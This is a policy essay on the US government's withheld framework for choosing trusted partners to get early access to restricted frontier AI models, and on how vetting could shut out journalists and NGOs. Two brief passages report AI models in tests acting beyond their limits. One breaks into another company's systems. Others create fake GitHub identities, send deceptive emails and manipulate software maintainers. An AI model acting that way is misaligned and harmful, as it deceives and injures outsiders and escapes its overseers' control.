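Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework and related records from four government bodies on 7 August. It received nothing and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, one of which is that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. An official who resents such limits could punish a company by refusing its customers early access,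 and nobody outside the government could tell without the records.

Justin Hendrix supported the suit as editor of the nonprofit news organization Tech Policy Press (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index the government had to supply.

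| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing act, privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 act, confidential business information |

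The first message about partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore clearing organizations for early access before they had finished the rules, although they may have worked from a draft. The number of partners is unknown, because each message could cover one company or many.

The government says it drew the list of partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that the AI companies supply the names of existing customers and officials decide which of them to clear. If so, an NGO that is not already a customer may never be considered, even if officials would have approved it. A newsroom that pays for an ordinary subscription might not be considered either, since the companies presumably do not submit the name of every account holder.

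The case for hiding the names is reasonable. A public list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would tell foreign spies whom to target, and AI companies don't want competitors to see their customers. Neither reason explains why the government can't publish its criteria for choosing partners. Its national security argument is also hard to reconcile with what an unnamed official told Axios in August, that the government had no duty to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken carelessly. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal yet.

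The government identified only one record on its legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, the draft order from May. Protect Democracy also asked for Gold Eagle's terms of participation, but the index lists no record under that description.

### The testing centre and the new auditors

The Commerce Department's testing centre could be a check on political decisions about access. If officials said a model was too dangerous for a university laboratory, the centre's technical staff could say whether the test results supported them. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the centre, apparently the same body under a new name, were informally answering to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence and makes it less useful as a second opinion, though it doesn't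 show that anyone changed a test result.

Outside auditors may also soon get access through a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

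On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up its own safety-monitoring team by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

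An auditor with enough access could catch a company that exaggerates how safe its model is. But the company hires the auditor, and under the accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's board. It is unclear whether the public will see them. An auditor of a company's controls also has no particular reason to examine how the government picks trusted partners.

The rules could change again early in 2027. The task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability.

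### Whether any oversight body has access

The public record does not show whether any news organization, watchdog NGO or independent researcher is a trusted partner. The government has withheld every message that names a partner, so some may have been included. But the order's emphasis on infrastructure and the use of customer lists both suggest that such partners would be rare. A university that buys AI services and runs a hospital might be a partner, but its political scientists or journalism students would not necessarily have access to the model.

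Independent researchers have a better chance of getting access through the companies. OpenAI has given some vetted security researchers access to its cyber-capable models, and developers hire outside firms to test their systems. Nolan reports that one of these firms, Irregular, was running a cybersecurity test for Meta when a model gained unintended internet access and broke into another company's systems. A contractor can learn a great deal about a model from testing it, but it depends on the developer for work and may need permission to publish.

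The public demands have so far been mostly for documents. The coalition letter and the Protect Democracy lawsuit both seek the framework, and the lawsuit also seeks the partners' names and the legal basis. Neither seeks to have the government give a model to a newspaper or an NGO. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI into a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argues that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it. Moving the decisions to a civilian agency would change which officials make them but would not by itself give outside investigators a model to test.

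### What an oversight body could do with a restricted model

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by giving them internet access and switching off important cyber-safety filters. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and manipulated people who maintain software projects. Outside testers who could use only the public version, with its filters on, might never have seen this.

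An independent group could do similar work on questions that a government institute might prefer to avoid. It could test whether a model that police use to search seized phones invents evidence, or whether an agency's supposedly secure benefits website has flaws that a restricted model can find in an hour. It would need to run the website test on a copy or with legal permission, because breaking into a live government system is a crime even if the purpose is to expose a danger.

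Some oversight bodies would also want the models for their own protection. A human rights group that keeps witnesses' names on its computers is an obvious target for a hostile intelligence service. The group could use a restricted model to find weaknesses in its network before an attacker finds them. That use is close to the order's stated purpose of strengthening cybersecurity, though few officials would count a small NGO as critical infrastructure.

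The institute's tests also show why giving such groups access is risky even if none of them is an impostor. The institute meant its experiment to be safe, but its models still targeted outsiders. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. A newspaper with two computer specialists would struggle to do the same, and a mistake could harm people who had nothing to do with its investigation.

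## Does the record of press and NGO controls carry over to AI access?

How Russia, India and the other countries have treated the press and NGOs can help predict how officials will treat applicants for restricted AI models, but only as far as access to a model resembles a press card or an NGO registration. There is no public evidence so far that US officials have refused a critic early access, so the comparison supports only predictions.

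### Where the comparison holds

An oversight body may need clearance from agencies it investigates. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to design the framework. A newspaper investigating NSA surveillance would be in much the same position as a Tanzanian reporter whose accreditation board includes the government's spokesperson.

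The Defense Department was already in a dispute with one developer, Anthropic. It had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but feared that officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were clashing with (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He was talking about AI developers, though officials could use the same discretion against a newspaper.

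That discretion is broad. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the classified threshold for covered models may let officials widen or narrow their review without telling the public. In late June the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Officials presumably know more now that they have finished the framework, but applicants still don't know the requirements.

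Partners may also need fresh approval much more often than journalists do. CNN reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in June that the government was approving access to the company's new model "customer by customer". If officials repeat this for each new model, a partner could face a decision every few months, whereas an Indian NGO faces one every five years. An NGO hoping to get the next model would have a reason to postpone a report that might annoy those officials.

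Refusals are even harder to see than in India, where the home ministry's website at least gives the number of expired registrations. If officials work from the companies' customer lists, as the government's court filing suggests, they never have to refuse an NGO that no company has put forward.

### What the differences change

The most important difference is that misuse of a model can injure people who have nothing to do with the applicant. TheZvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5* argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers could do a lot of damage before anyone fixed the flaws. That head start only works if somebody keeps attackers out. This rules out open admission like the OSCE's and weakens the view that a government should have no part in approval, but it doesn't give officials a reason to consider what an applicant has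 published.

A second difference is that a reporter who is refused accreditation may still publish. The Inter-American Court objected to Costa Rica's licensing because it stopped people from exercising a right, and nobody has an established right to use Mythos 5. A White House pass is a better legal comparison, but even that may overstate the claim to AI access. Robert Sherrill won because the White House had opened its press rooms to Washington journalists in general, and the government has never opened early access to AI models in that way. A newspaper would have a better case if it could prove that officials had refused it access because of its coverage, but that would be hard to prove if the process was secret. Ball hopes that courts will treat the creation and use of frontier AI as protected expression. TheZvi doubts they will, and expects that a government unable to control the use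 of powerful models would try to stop companies from training them.

Early access may also matter less than a press pass because it doesn't last long. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 26 June that only approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then released it to the public on 9 July. A newspaper that waited those 13 days probably lost little. It would lose much more if the wait grew to six months, which the order allows, or if the newspaper needed a version without safeguards that is never released to the public.

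A third difference is that private companies also decide who gets access. A White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", while Quartz (2026) described the list of early users of GPT-5.6 as curated by the state. An applicant that hears nothing can't tell whether the company or the government turned it down, and each can blame the other. Safeguards that bind only the government would leave a company free to refuse a newspaper that was investigating it. But there are several companies, and if one refuses a critic, another might want it as a customer. Having several companies helps less when the government must approve every company's list.

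Finally, applicants can use the open-weight models that the framework leaves out as partial substitutes. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). An NGO that wanted to search a benefits website's code for flaws might do well enough with an open model, so a refusal would harm it less than it harms a Tanzanian journalist, who has no such alternative to accreditation.

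Substitutes also weaken the security argument, because an impostor who is refused access can download the same open model. Refusals protect people less as open models improve. But one benchmark doesn't establish that an open model is as good as a restricted one at finding security flaws. And no substitute lets a newspaper check a company's claims about its own restricted model.

### An invented example

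This example uses invented numbers to show how far the danger of misuse can justify a biased vetter. Suppose 200 organizations apply for access to a restricted model. A neutral vetter admits 90 percent of genuine applicants and 10 percent of impostors. A self-interested government admits 90 percent of the genuine applicants that do not investigate it, 30 percent of those that do, and 5 percent of impostors.

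| Invented applicants | Number | Neutral vetter admits | Self-interested government admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, do not investigate the government | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Genuine, investigate the government | 60 | 54 | 18 |
| Impostors | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The government stops one more impostor than the neutral vetter but turns away 36 investigators, all of them its critics. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one impostor can do.

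Suppose each genuine user brings the public one unit of benefit, and let *h* be the expected harm from one impostor, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. For example, a 1 percent chance of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage makes *h* equal to 10. The net benefit is then 162 − 2*h* under the neutral vetter, 126 − *h* under the government, and zero if nobody gets the model.

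| Expected harm per impostor (*h*) | Neutral vetter | Self-interested government | Nobody admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 142 | 116 | 0 |
| 36 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 | −38 | 26 | 0 |
| 150 | −138 | −24 | 0 |

The neutral vetter does better when an impostor would do less than 36 units of harm. Between 36 and 126 units, the biased government does better, even though it shuts out most of its critics. Above 126, a single impostor would do more harm than all the genuine users do good, so nobody should have the model on these terms. A government that says a model could be catastrophic in the wrong hands therefore has to explain why it is giving the model to a hundred companies.

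The range depends on the assumptions. If each investigator is worth three units, because an exposed abuse benefits many people, the neutral vetter stays ahead until *h* reaches 108. Closer supervision of users would also help the neutral vetter. If it cut *h* from 100 to 20, the neutral vetter would go from well behind to slightly ahead, at 122 against 106.

An outsider who saw only the totals could easily miss the bias. The neutral vetter approves 82 percent of all applicants and the government about 64 percent, which might mean the government is more careful. The difference between 90 and 30 percent appears only when somebody counts investigators separately.

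### How defenders of government selection can answer

Defenders can reasonably reject the figure of 30 percent, since nobody has shown that US officials turn critics away. They can also argue that the example favors the neutral vetter. A private body has no intelligence files and might admit half of the impostors, ten instead of two. The government would then stop nine more impostors with the same loss of 36 investigators, and government vetting would be the better choice once *h* exceeded four units.

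This is a strong reply, because if private checks were that poor, even a moderately dangerous model would justify letting a biased government decide who gets access. But the reply depends on the government's information, and another body could use that information to make the decision itself. For example, officials could report that an applicant's supposed employee works for a foreign intelligence service, and the other body could decide whether to admit the applicant.

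Supporters of the 2026 arrangement mostly argue that the government has to check dangerous models somehow. In May, ARI (2026) praised the administration's reported plan to screen models before release and said that voluntary oversight led by developers was no longer enough. OpenAI called the June order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but criticised the administration for dismantling earlier rules. The policy analysts The Register contacted for *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* all thought some sort of rule was better than none.

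Many of the critics accept that much. ARI went on to lead the coalition that wanted the framework published, and the ARI letter warned of a "power to deny or restrict access for the general public". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, said the process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want more customers. Ball goes further than most and, in TheZvi's summary, considers restricted access to frontier AI incompatible with a democratic republic. TheZvi replies that some limits at the very frontier are inevitable and that good versions of them may be possible.

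Most of this debate concerns AI companies, their customers and the general public. Few participants discuss journalists or NGOs, whose position depends heavily on the details of the selection process.

### Safeguards and the failures they address

The press and NGO cases suggest several safeguards, each aimed at a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
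| Published criteria | Officials favour allies and nobody can prove it | Lakewood's permits for newspaper racks |
| Written reasons | An applicant can't correct a mistake | Robert Sherrill's unexplained refusal |
| Deadlines | Delay works as a refusal | Large grants awaiting approval in Georgia |
| Appeal | An unfair refusal stands | Oxfam India's lost registration |
| Approval by default on renewal | Fear of expiry softens criticism | Delayed press cards for US media in China |
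| Several approvers | One conflicted body controls all access | Tanzania's accreditation board |
| Limits on what the state learns | Officials discover who is investigating what | Russia's draft order on bank records |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. In an August letter, senators asked the administration for its public process and standards for limiting customers' access, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security.

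Impostors can use published criteria to learn what to fake. That is a good reason to hide the details of a background check, but requirements to prove who owns an organization or to keep the model on a secure network are hard to fake even for someone who has read them. A more serious problem is that public criteria can still exclude critics. If only operators of critical infrastructure are eligible, no newspaper will qualify. To avoid this, the criteria would have to name oversight work as a legitimate purpose.

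Written reasons for a refusal could reveal how an intelligence service identified a spy. In that case, officials could give the applicant a summary and show the rest to a judge with security clearance. Most refusals shouldn't need this. For example, an NGO refused for storing passwords badly could hear the reason, fix the problem and apply again.

Deadlines may push busy officials to refuse anyone they are unsure about, or to let in someone they should have investigated. Deadlines also have to be short enough to keep up with AI releases. The EU's limit of 80 working days for researchers' requests is about 16 weeks, so an applicant on that timetable would have received a decision on access to GPT-5.6 long after its public release. Officials would do better to approve organizations in advance, for a period that covers several models.

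Appeals are also slow, and a judge who may know little about AI will usually defer to a security agency. A panel with technical staff could decide faster, but its independence would be hard to protect. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, apart from those of the Federal Reserve. The president might also be able to dismiss the members of a federal appeals panel with the power to overrule officials.

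If renewals were approved by default, a partner would keep its status unless officials gave a specific reason to end it. However, a trustworthy newsroom can be hacked or change owners, and its account would then stay open. Officials could therefore keep the power to suspend an account in an emergency, with the suspension lapsing after, say, two weeks unless they justify it. First-time applicants should not get default approval, because an impostor could then gain access just by waiting for a backlog.

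Having several approvers helps only if any one of them can grant access alone. If officials from several agencies choose partners and each has a veto, adding more officials will lead to more refusals, as it has on the UN committee that admits NGOs. In another example with invented numbers, three approvers decide independently, and each admits 70 percent of critics and 10 percent of impostors. If all three must agree, 34 percent of critics and 0.1 percent of impostors get in. If one approval is enough, 97 percent of critics and 27 percent of impostors get in.

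Neither result is attractive for a dangerous model. A better design would split the decision. Every applicant would have to pass one strict check of identity and security, and then any one of several bodies could accept the applicant's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a related division for deciding which models the order covers. Federally funded research centres would assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation answers the objection about cost by pointing out that these centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, so they would be poorly placed to judge a newspaper investigating the Pentagon. Ball prefers private technical bodies under government supervision.

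Limits on what the state learns may matter most to journalists, but security officials have good reason to resist such limits. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that officials may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A utility might accept this, but a newspaper that used a model to examine leaked files could expose its source if officials saw what its reporters had typed.

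But records of use are also one of the best ways to catch an impostor who has passed the first check, and without them *h* would rise for everyone. The AI company could keep the records and give them to the government only under a court order, or when automatic monitoring detected an attack on an outside system. That would protect a newspaper investigating the government, but one investigating the AI company would need an outside custodian for the records or a copy of the model to run on its own secure machines. Few companies would hand over a copy, and anyone who stole it could use it without monitoring.
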